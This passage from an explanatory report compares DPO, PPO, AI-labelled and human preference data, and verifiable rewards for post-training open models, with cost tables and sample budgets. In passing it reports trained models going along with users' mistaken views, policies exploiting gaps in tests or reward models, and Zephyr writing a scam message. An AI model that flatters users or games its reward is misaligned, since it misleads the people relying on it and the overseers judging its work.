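Rafailov and colleagues first compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. On news articles, which were not in the training data, the figures were 36% and 26%. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

The evidence on dialogue was weaker. The researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to outperform a small pretrained model, so they compared DPO with picking the best of 128 answers, which they treated as a rough stand-in for PPO.

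Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that PPO can do much better with careful tuning. With their first PPO setup, the share of introductory programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts fell from 38.6% to 18.0%. It rose to 44.4% when they rescaled the advantages, used much larger batches and gradually updated the reference model.

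With these improvements, PPO beat DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. The gap was far larger on competitive programming problems. The model solved 15.2% of them before either method, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which led it to write meaningless code. PPO had an advantage on this test that it lacks in ordinary RLHF, because the reward came from running the programs instead of from an imperfect reward model.

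Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI ran the best-controlled comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). They trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with each method on the same five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 tests. It was 2.9 points better at coding but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness.

| Model, all with 13 billion parameters | Average score |
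|---|---|
| Tülu 2, instruction fine-tuning only | 56.8 |
| DPO on the worst of 14 datasets | 51.5 |
| DPO on the best dataset | 61.0 |
| PPO on the best dataset | 62.2 |
| PPO on the best dataset, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 57.7 |

On the best dataset, DPO gained 4.2 points, while PPO with a reward model of the same size gained 5.4. The dataset mattered far more than the algorithm, so a small group would usually do better to spend its time finding good preference pairs than getting PPO to work. Llama 2-Chat's lower average is only weak evidence against Meta's method, because the two models were trained on different demonstrations. Llama 2-Chat was much worse at reasoning but much better at truthfulness.

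### The limits of fixed pairs

PPO generates new answers throughout training, whereas ordinary DPO learns only from the answers in its pairs. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible answers and a single label, which prefers A to B:

| Probability of each answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best policy for PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of many best policies for DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

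If the policy gives A probability $a$ and B probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This loss is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, so a policy that nearly always writes C can have the same loss as one that always writes A. PPO would never settle on C, because the reference model never writes C and the KL penalty would be infinite.

The example is extreme, and a real model that starts from the reference model is unlikely to reach that state. But it shows that the equivalence between DPO's objective and PPO's depends on labels covering the possible answers. In a small simulation with eight answers per prompt, DPO raised the probability of an answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer appeared in no pair.

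The problem gets worse when another model wrote the pairs. Xu and colleagues applied DPO to a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca's demonstrations, using a public set of safety comparisons. Only 55.4% of the resulting model's answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the comparison data before running DPO raised the share to 71.8%. When the model wrote new pairs over several rounds and a reward model labelled them, the share rose to 99.9%, although the answers were less helpful than PPO's.

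Even a model's own answers become outdated as it trains. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers. A downloaded reward model scored the chat answers, and a program checked the mathematics. The chat columns below give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, with two versions of GPT-4 as judges.

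| Training method | Chat, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Chat, GPT-4o as judge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after Meta's | 27.3% | 32.0% | 47.4% |
| DPO, answers from the starting model only | 53.2% | 39.4% | 53.7% |
| DPO, answering model updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| DPO, answering model updated every step | 83.1% | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 58.1% |

DPO did about as well as GRPO when trained on fresh answers, so its main weakness here was the old data rather than the loss. Updating the model that generates the answers every ten steps worked almost as well as updating it every step. It is also easier to run, because the GPUs can generate all the answers for the next ten steps in parallel.

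Training on newly generated answers brings back much of the cost that DPO removed. People or software must label the answers, and Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 H200 GPUs, eight of them only to generate answers. They also report that DPO training was often unstable until they adjusted the optimiser's settings.

Repeated rounds may also help because they use a separate preference model to label the new answers. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) identifies this model as a key factor, based on controlled experiments. If that is right, a group could fit a preference model to its existing pairs and replace the original yes-or-no labels with the model's predicted probabilities, without generating new answers. Zhang proposes a method of this kind.

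### Labels from a language model

The simplest form of AI feedback is to show a language model a prompt and two answers and ask which is better. Models may favour whichever answer comes first, so a careful developer asks again with the order reversed. Alternatively, the model can score each answer separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The developer then averages each answer's scores and pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.

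In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, about eleven times as much, excluding setup costs. The gap is wider when one request covers many answers. *HRLAIF* reports that GPT-3.5 could label nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32, while human labels for the same prompt would cost about ¥150. AI prices have since fallen, and Lambert notes that labelling models keep improving while the cost of human work stays roughly constant.

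AI labels remove the cost of human labellers but not the cost of reinforcement learning. Srivastava and Aggarwal point out that a group using AI labels with PPO still has to pay for all the computing.

Lambert describes AI preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". Noise is easier to fix than bias. If each labeller picks the better answer 65% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will pick it 76% of the time. Asking a model five times helps much less if it makes the same mistake every time. A reward model, or a model trained with DPO, will learn that mistake as if it were a preference.

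Language models used as judges are often biased towards length. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When they asked it only which summary was better, it chose DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, it chose DPO's 54% of the time, which changed the winner from PPO to DPO and was closer to the 58% of the time that people chose DPO's.

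Training on AI labels can pass on this bias toward longer answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared two models trained on AI labels with the instruction-tuned model they started from. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates from 63% to 59% and from 67% to 63%, so length explained part of the improvement but not most of it. Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers grow longer during chat training because their reward model favoured length, so they chose the version of the model with the best reward after adjusting for length.

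A model may also favour answers written in its own style. This is especially a problem when the same model labels the training pairs and evaluates the trained model, because the trained model can score well just by matching the evaluator's preferences.

*HRLAIF* also found AI labels markedly less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. Labelling mathematics and multiple-choice prompts in several stages raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and the cost per prompt only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

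Despite these biases, AI-labelled datasets did better than human-labelled ones in tests by Ivison and colleagues. DPO training on UltraFeedback, the best AI-labelled set, gave an average score of 61.0, compared with 58.1 for Anthropic's, the best human-labelled set. But the datasets also had different prompts and answers, and some of the tests used GPT-4 as the judge, which may favour models trained on GPT-4's labels. AlpacaFarm's data allows a closer comparison, and the gap there was small. GPT-4's labels gave 56.9 and human labels 56.2, even though the GPT-4 set was twice as large.

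Human labels have biases of their own. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare anonymous models, cut Tülu 2's safety score from 91.8 to as low as 58.1. The volunteers seem to have often preferred the more toxic answer.

### Zephyr 7B

In October 2023, a team at Hugging Face combined DPO with AI labels to make Zephyr 7B. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that most "aligned" open models had until then received only instruction fine-tuning, and that people needed several months after DPO's release to find data and settings that worked. Lambert, who worked on Zephyr, credits it and Tülu 2 with making DPO popular among open developers.

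*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) started with Mistral 7B, a strong pretrained model. For instruction fine-tuning, the team used UltraChat, a public set of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5. Training on all of it produced a model that made capitalisation mistakes and, when asked how to clean a car, said it had no personal experiences. The team corrected the capitalisation, removed unhelpful answers and kept about 200,000 conversations.

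The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by various models and scored by GPT-4. The team took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always choosing the worst would have made the pairs less varied and the two answers in each too easy to tell apart.

Each training run took two to four hours on 16 A100s, which would cost $64 to $128 at $2 per GPU-hour. The team paid nothing for labels because UltraFeedback was already public. At the prices in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, labelling 64,000 pairs would have cost about $3,800 with a model and $43,000 with people.

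GPT-4 judged the results on two tests. MT-Bench scores answers to two-turn conversations out of 10, and AlpacaEval measures the win rate against text-davinci-003.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B with instruction fine-tuning | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| The same, then one pass of DPO instead | 7.00 | 86.1% |
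| Zephyr 7B, with three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 6.86 | 92.7% |

With a tenth of the parameters and no new human labels, Zephyr scored higher than Llama 2-Chat 70B on MT-Bench and slightly lower on AlpacaEval. This was impressive for such a cheap model, but it doesn't show that DPO with AI labels is better than Meta's RLHF, because the pretrained models were different and GPT-4 both labelled Zephyr's training data and judged the tests.

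The other rows of the table suggest that most of Zephyr's ability to chat came from instruction fine-tuning. One pass of DPO raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36, but the gain on AlpacaEval was smaller than the margin of error. Three passes helped on both tests, even though the model had by then almost memorised the training pairs. Fine-tuning on the best answers alone made the model worse, as in AlpacaFarm, so the rejected answers seem to have been useful. DPO without instruction fine-tuning failed, partly because the model never properly learned the format of a conversation.

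Zephyr was much weaker than commercial models at mathematics and coding. It scored 61.4% on the MMLU exam, while Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 69.8%. Tunstall and colleagues did no safety training, and when asked for a scam text message, the model wrote one and added a note that it was for educational purposes. Tunstall and colleagues suggested including harmful requests in the DPO data, which would require someone to decide how the model should respond to them.

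### Verifiable rewards

Open-source developers returned to reinforcement learning through tasks where a program can check the answer. A verifiable reward might be 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests. These checks replace both the labellers and the reward model, so the policy can't exploit a reward model's errors, although it may still exploit gaps in the tests.

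DeepSeek drew wide attention to the method with R1-Zero, which it trained from a pretrained model without instruction fine-tuning first. The rewards depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. According to Türkoğlu, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Checking answers takes care, since a program has to recognise that 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. Lanchantin and colleagues removed proofs from their training problems because matching a final answer can't verify them, and multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer. They also removed problems written by models because the reference answers may be wrong. This filtering left about 261,000 problems.

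The same checks can produce preference pairs for DPO, in which a correct answer is preferred to an incorrect one. Lanchantin and colleagues got about the same accuracy in mathematics from DPO as from GRPO, but Xu and colleagues found that repeated rounds of DPO made their models worse at programming, even though running the tests gave nearly perfect labels. Their 7-billion-parameter model went from solving 30.0% of introductory problems to 20.9%. One possible reason is that many pairs were off-policy, because Xu's team used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer when the model failed to solve a problem.

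Lambert's *Preference Data* describes preference pairs that don't need a correct answer. A developer can ask a model to write a poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with "g", and then ask for a poem without that rule. The first poem becomes the preferred answer to the request with the rule, and the second becomes the rejected one.

A program can check that every sentence of a poem starts with "g", but not whether the poem is any good, so it would accept the word "goldfish" repeated ten times. It also cannot tell whether a condolence letter is tactful, or whether a question about medicine doses comes from a worried parent or someone planning to hurt themselves. Human comparisons can capture these kinds of judgement. DeepSeek's researchers described extending reinforcement learning to tasks without reliable checks as an open problem.

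Training on mathematics also does little to improve other kinds of answers. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, mathematics accuracy rose from 47.4% to 58.7%, but the chat win rate rose only from 32.0% to 36.2%. Training only on chat raised the win rate to 62.8% and cut mathematics accuracy to 35.0%. Training on both gave 57.3% in mathematics and 65.6% in chat, so a group that wants a general assistant is better off combining the two kinds of reward.

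### What open developers use now

By late 2024, open developers had settled on instruction fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all follow this sequence and use models instead of human labellers for the preference pairs.

According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the answers for OLMo 2 came from 20 outside models and from early versions of OLMo 2, which made some of the data on-policy. GPT-4o scored each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. As with Zephyr, the developers used the answer with the highest average score as the preferred one and chose the rejected one at random from the rest.

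Olmo 3's developers built many of its preference pairs without a judge, by assuming that a larger model's answer was better than a smaller one's. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 such pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller, wrote the rejected one. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 open models.

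| Model | Source of the answers | How the preferred answer was chosen | Reinforcement learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (2023) | four models per prompt | GPT-4's scores | none |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Llama 3's own successive versions | human labellers | none |
| OLMo 2 | 20 outside models and its own early versions | GPT-4o's scores | verifiable rewards |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | a large and a small Qwen3 model, and a pool of 23 models | model size, or GPT-4.1 | verifiable rewards, with a model as judge for chat |

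These shortcuts can have side effects. After DPO, Olmo 3 7B went along with users' mistaken views more than twice as often as before, and reinforcement learning didn't bring the rate back down. Pairs based on model size led to more of this behaviour than pairs judged by GPT-4.1. People also tend to reward agreement, so human labels might not have prevented it, but a team that reads its own comparisons is more likely to notice it.

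It is unclear how many open developers still buy human preference data. The three models with the best-documented training recipes all come from the Allen Institute for AI, which may not be typical. Meta and NVIDIA have both bought human comparisons for openly released models. Lambert says many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or downloaded reward models. He also says that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The mix of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is generally unknown.

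Interconnects reported in early 2025 that all of the largest laboratories still used human data for parts of training and evaluation, even though each human preference cost $5 to $20. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, and he expects projects that grow large enough to add human data eventually.

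## What a fixed budget buys

A group that follows Lambert's advice and starts with AI feedback still has to decide how much to spend on it and how to divide its budget between demonstrations and preference pairs. Researchers at Georgia Tech and in Singapore have tested these choices by training many small models on fixed budgets. Two of their three papers share authors and the third reuses much of the same data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

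### Demonstrations or preference pairs

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, carried out more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They set budgets of 100 to 20,000 training examples and made all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the examples demonstrations. The rest were preference pairs, usually for DPO. They tested summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school math separately.

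With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, a mixture of demonstrations and pairs did better, often one with more pairs than demonstrations. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. In mathematics, the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

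Without demonstrations, DPO applied directly to a pretrained model barely improved small models on any task, and barely improved mathematics results even at 8 billion parameters. Devoting less than a tenth of the budget to demonstrations before DPO improved mathematics results by 15 to 20%.

In one test problem, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together, one priced at $33 and the other at twice that. The pretrained Llama gave the price of the boots as $200 without showing any working. After DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, it wrote numbered steps, but they made no sense and it got stuck repeating one. After training on 1,000 demonstrations and then DPO on 9,000 preference pairs, it reached the correct answer, $104, in three steps. Raghavendra and colleagues explain that the pretrained model rarely writes out its reasoning, and DPO penalises moving far from the model it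 starts with. A few demonstrations teach the format, so DPO then starts from a model that already uses it.

Training without demonstrations is even less practical than these results suggest. To get usable pairs for mathematics, the researchers had to generate the answers with a model they had already fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations.

When a budget is counted in examples, a demonstration and a preference pair count as equally expensive. With GPT-4o, a mathematics demonstration cost the researchers $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. For human work, they cite $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per label. They recalculated their results for price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Once the model had some demonstrations, spending extra money on pairs usually helped more, except when demonstrations were much cheaper than pairs. Small groups are often in that position because they can download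 demonstrations for free, but they can then spend their money on pairs.

### How exact the split has to be

Wang and colleagues in Singapore looked for the whole range of splits that do nearly as well as the best one. If $r$ is the share of the budget spent on demonstrations and $P(r)$ is the resulting score, the near-best range at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

$$R_\varepsilon = \left\{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\max_{r'} P(r') \,\right\}$$

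For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, 55 to 75% of the possible splits came within 10% of the best score on most tasks. If the best split scored 80, for example, this would include every split that scored at least 72.

But a 10% tolerance is generous. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, DPO on the best dataset raised Tülu 2's average from 56.8 to 61.0, so the model with no preference training would have counted as near-best. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with Qwen2.5 7B on helpfulness, where training raised the score only from about 2.0 to 2.3, so the choice of split could make little difference.

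At the stricter 5% tolerance, an even split landed in the near-best range only 20 to 60% of the time, depending on the task and model family, compared with 90 to 95% for splits chosen with the help of a small model. Wang and colleagues recommend trying five splits on a small model from the same family and using the middle of its near-best range for the large one. With 10,000 examples per run, the five small runs cost about $2.10 in computing, the same as one run of the 8B model.

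The $2.10 excludes the cost of labels. The five splits run from all demonstrations to all pairs, so the search needs 10,000 of each, twice as many examples as the final model uses. This is not a problem with downloaded or model-written data, but with human labels at $0.50 to $1.00 each, the extra 10,000 examples would add $5,000 to $10,000. The method is also meant for budgets of at least 5,000 examples, because results below that size were noisy.

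### Why computing is cheap here and expensive in large runs

Wang and colleagues estimate that the computing for one training example costs between $0.00002 for a demonstration on a 1-billion-parameter model and $0.0003 for a DPO pair on an 8-billion-parameter model. A human label therefore costs at least 1,600 times as much as training on it. Even a synthetic label, at about $0.001, costs more than the computing. Raghavendra and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples in about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour, or about $0.000175 per example.

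These prices seem hard to reconcile with the cost of post-training Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues report that they spent 56 days on the 32B Think model, using a cluster of 1,024 H100s, and that post-training took about nine of those days. At their rate of $2 per GPU-hour, those nine days cost about $440,000.

The training in the two studies of how to split a budget had little in common with Olmo 3's. The studies used LoRA on models with at most 14 billion parameters, generally went through 20,000 or fewer examples once or twice, and mostly used DPO, which generates no text during training. Olmo 3 took millions of examples, repeated runs and reinforcement learning with very long answers, and its developers had no large bill for human labels to weigh against the cost of computing.

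Computing can also cost a small group more than data. In *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection* (2026), fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA took at most 1.5 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning on all its weights took 92 to 108. At $2 an hour, the fine-tuning cost at most $3 and the reinforcement learning roughly $200. The reinforcement learning covered about 6,400 questions, so each cost about $0.03, a hundred times the highest figure from Wang and colleagues. At the same hourly rate, the estimates in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) for LoRA runs on H100s come to $22 for instruction fine-tuning, $65 for DPO and $320 to $640 for GRPO.

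The split between instruction fine-tuning and DPO matters more when GPU time is the scarce resource. DPO takes two to three times as much GPU time per example as instruction fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues measured the budget in GPU time, the range of near-best splits for mathematics shrank to a single split on their 1B Llama model, and covered only a quarter of the possible splits on the 8B model at 10% tolerance.

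### Human and synthetic pairs for the same money

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on one kind or the other, fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then running DPO on the pairs. They used a language model to compare each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts.

Human pairs were priced at $1.30 each, and synthetic pairs at $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic pairs for helpfulness.

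An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 wrote the synthetic conversations and answers. Qwen3-32B then judged each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the majority decided the label. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on helpfulness data. On average, 92% of the votes for a pair agreed with the majority, so most votes didn't affect the label. One vote per pair would have reduced the cost of about 105,000 pairs to roughly $48, but the labels would have been somewhat noisier and more biased by the order of the answers.

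Most of the improvement from the synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that the models levelled off, and some got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. For a group that can't afford a full evaluation every time, counting unfinished answers is a cheap way to spot possible trouble, though a steady count doesn't prove that more training is safe.

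Human data hardly helped at $1,000 or less. At $13,000, which paid for 10,000 pairs, it overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization it didn't catch up for any of the three. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and small amounts of human data made it worse:

| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summarization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
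| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A group that spent $3,900 on labels would have ended up with a worse summariser than the one it downloaded. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set can disrupt a model's existing skill before there is enough data to improve on it. Llama and Olmo could barely summarise to begin with, so they had little skill to disrupt.

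Human labels also vary in quality. On helpfulness, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 kept improving the models as the budget grew. A dataset that infers preferences from Reddit votes left all three models worse than before training, perhaps because jokes and visibility also attract votes.

### Why the mixtures failed

The researchers also tried buying both kinds of data with $13,000. If a share $\alpha$ of the money goes on human pairs at price $c_h$ and the rest on synthetic pairs at price $c_s$, the numbers of pairs are in the ratio

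$$\frac{n_h}{n_s} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_s}{c_h}$$

For helpfulness data, a human preference pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one. A budget that puts 90% toward human pairs still buys more than 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. The two counts are close to equal only when 99% of the budget goes to human pairs.

Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures of human and synthetic data that were 95% to 99% human. On average, no mixture beat the better of the two sources used alone, and several did worse than both. On summarization, Llama reached 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data, but only 52% to 56% with a mixture.

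That is a good reason not to mix the two kinds in one training set, but human and synthetic labels can work together in other ways. *Skywork-Reward-V2* started with fewer than 500,000 pairs verified by people and then curated tens of millions more automatically. The paper reports that human effort covered only a couple of percent of the final pool but drove most of the gains. However, it trained a reward model rather than an assistant, and verifying 500,000 pairs is far beyond a small group's means. Banerjee and colleagues themselves suggest testing small amounts of carefully targeted human data.

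### Testing the case for synthetic data

OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss-20b judged the results, and two of the researchers checked its judgments on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time, while one agreed with the judge 72% of the time and the other 76%. On summarization, they agreed with each other 60% of the time, and with the judge 78% and 66%. People seem to agree with the judge about as often as they agree with each other, but with 50 comparisons per task, the margin of error is more than 10 percentage points.

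A judge can also favour models that learned from its own output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both teachers judge the results. The bias averaged 23.6% on their measure, about what would result if a model won 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other did. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from other series in the same families. It was 5.2% when the teachers supplied preference labels for DPO instead of answers to imitate.

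Banerjee and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using a Llama-based writer, a Qwen labeller and an OpenAI judge. GPT-4o had written some of Tülu 3's training data, however, so an indirect link remains. Li and colleagues found a bias of 19 to 22% when the writer had learned from the judge. The link here is much looser, so the bias is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

A simpler explanation may be that the test favoured the synthetic data's format. Its helpfulness prompts came from Anthropic's dataset, and the researchers had modelled their synthetic conversations on that dataset, down to the typical length. HelpSteer3's examples are nearly six times as long. Format can't fully explain the result, since Anthropic's data did worse than HelpSteer3 on the same test.

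A larger gap in the evidence is that all the training used DPO on fixed pairs. Nobody labelled new answers from the model as it improved, and human labellers may be most useful for that kind of data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this could matter a lot. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on batches of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the model generated 16 answers, and the program chose the pair whose outcome the reward model predicted with the least certainty. The researchers updated both the reward model and the policy after every batch. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels on the starting model's answers.

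At $1.30 each, 200,000 labels cost $260,000 and 20,000 cost $26,000. Asghari and colleagues simulated the labellers with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the tenfold saving also held for people, Banerjee's human results might look much better at $13,000. However, real labellers would have to work through more than 300 batches, with the GPUs idle after each one, and a small group would struggle to organise that.

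The synthetic price covers running the writer and the labeller but not training them, just as Alpaca's $600 left out the cost of training LLaMA and of OpenAI's RLHF. This is the right price for a small group, which can download both models, but it doesn't show that anyone could have produced the data for a cent a pair without earlier human work.

Banerjee and colleagues found similar patterns when they priced a human pair from $1.00 to $1.60, but the range of plausible prices is much wider. The 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000 at $0.10 each, the lowest price in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and $66,000 to $110,000 at the $6.60 to $11 estimated earlier for a HelpSteer3 comparison. A group that wants a general assistant can get them for free because NVIDIA has already released them. The choice between human and synthetic data therefore matters most to groups whose needs the public datasets don't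 cover.

### Planning $1,000

Suppose a charity wants an assistant that answers tenants' questions about housing, and starts from an 8-billion-parameter pretrained model. It can download general demonstrations and preference pairs for free, so it can spend its money on housing questions and testing. The budget doesn't include staff time.

| Item | Quantity and price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations written by a model | 5,000 at $0.0023 | $12 |
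| Synthetic preference pairs | 20,000 at $0.0102 | $204 |
| Three attempts at instruction fine-tuning and DPO with LoRA | 131 GPU-hours at $2 | $262 |
| Human comparisons for testing | 250 at $1.30 | $325 |
| Reserve for failed runs and longer answers | | $197 |

The training estimate uses the run times from *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, which give a far more conservative figure than the per-example prices from Wang and colleagues. A fifth of the new examples are demonstrations, close to the one-quarter share that worked well for Raghavendra and colleagues. Buying more synthetic pairs would make little sense because the gains levelled off so early.

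The plan spends more on testing with people than on training data. If the same kind of model wrote the data, labelled it and judged the result, the charity could easily miss a shared mistake about housing law. With 250 comparisons, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the test can detect a large improvement over the starting model but not a small one.

Spending the whole $1,000 on human preference pairs would be a poor choice, because 769 pairs barely improved Banerjee's models. If no available model could write acceptable answers, for example in a language it handles poorly, the charity would do better to pay people for demonstrations and stop after instruction fine-tuning. It could afford 400 demonstrations at $2.50 each, or 1,000 at $1.00 each, as many as LIMA used.

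### Planning $13,000

With $13,000, the charity could buy 10,000 human preference pairs, but it would have nothing left for training or tests. A safer plan is to spend the same $1,000 first and pay for human preferences only after the staff have seen where the first model fails.

| Item | Quantity and price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The $1,000 plan | | $1,000 |
| Human comparisons of the current model's answers, in two batches | 5,000 at $1.30 | $6,500 |
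| Second opinions on some of the pairs | 1,000 at $1.30 | $1,300 |
| Three reinforcement learning runs with LoRA | $640 each | $1,920 |
| Human comparisons for testing | 800 at $1.30 | $1,040 |
| Reserve | | $1,240 |

The charity would label 2,500 pairs, train on them, and have people compare the new model with the old one. If people don't prefer the new model, the charity can keep the $3,250 set aside for the second batch. Otherwise it collects the second batch from the improved model, which keeps the data closer to on-policy. The second opinions show how often labellers agree with each other, and so how much of their disagreement with a reward model is noise.

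Since mixing the two kinds of data failed, the charity should either train on the human pairs in a separate stage after the synthetic ones or use the human pairs to fit a reward model. None of the three budget studies tested this plan, and human data caught up on helpfulness at 10,000 pairs, twice the 5,000 available here. The plan depends on each label being more useful because the answers are fresh and the subject is narrow, which is plausible but unproven.

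The best use of the budget also depends on the price of each comparison. If the answers are long and the charity wants three judgements on each pair, a comparison could cost $6.60 instead of $1.30, and $6,500 would buy fewer than 1,000. The charity should then probably have its experts write a few hundred demonstrations and check the model's mistakes, and use a language model to label preferences.
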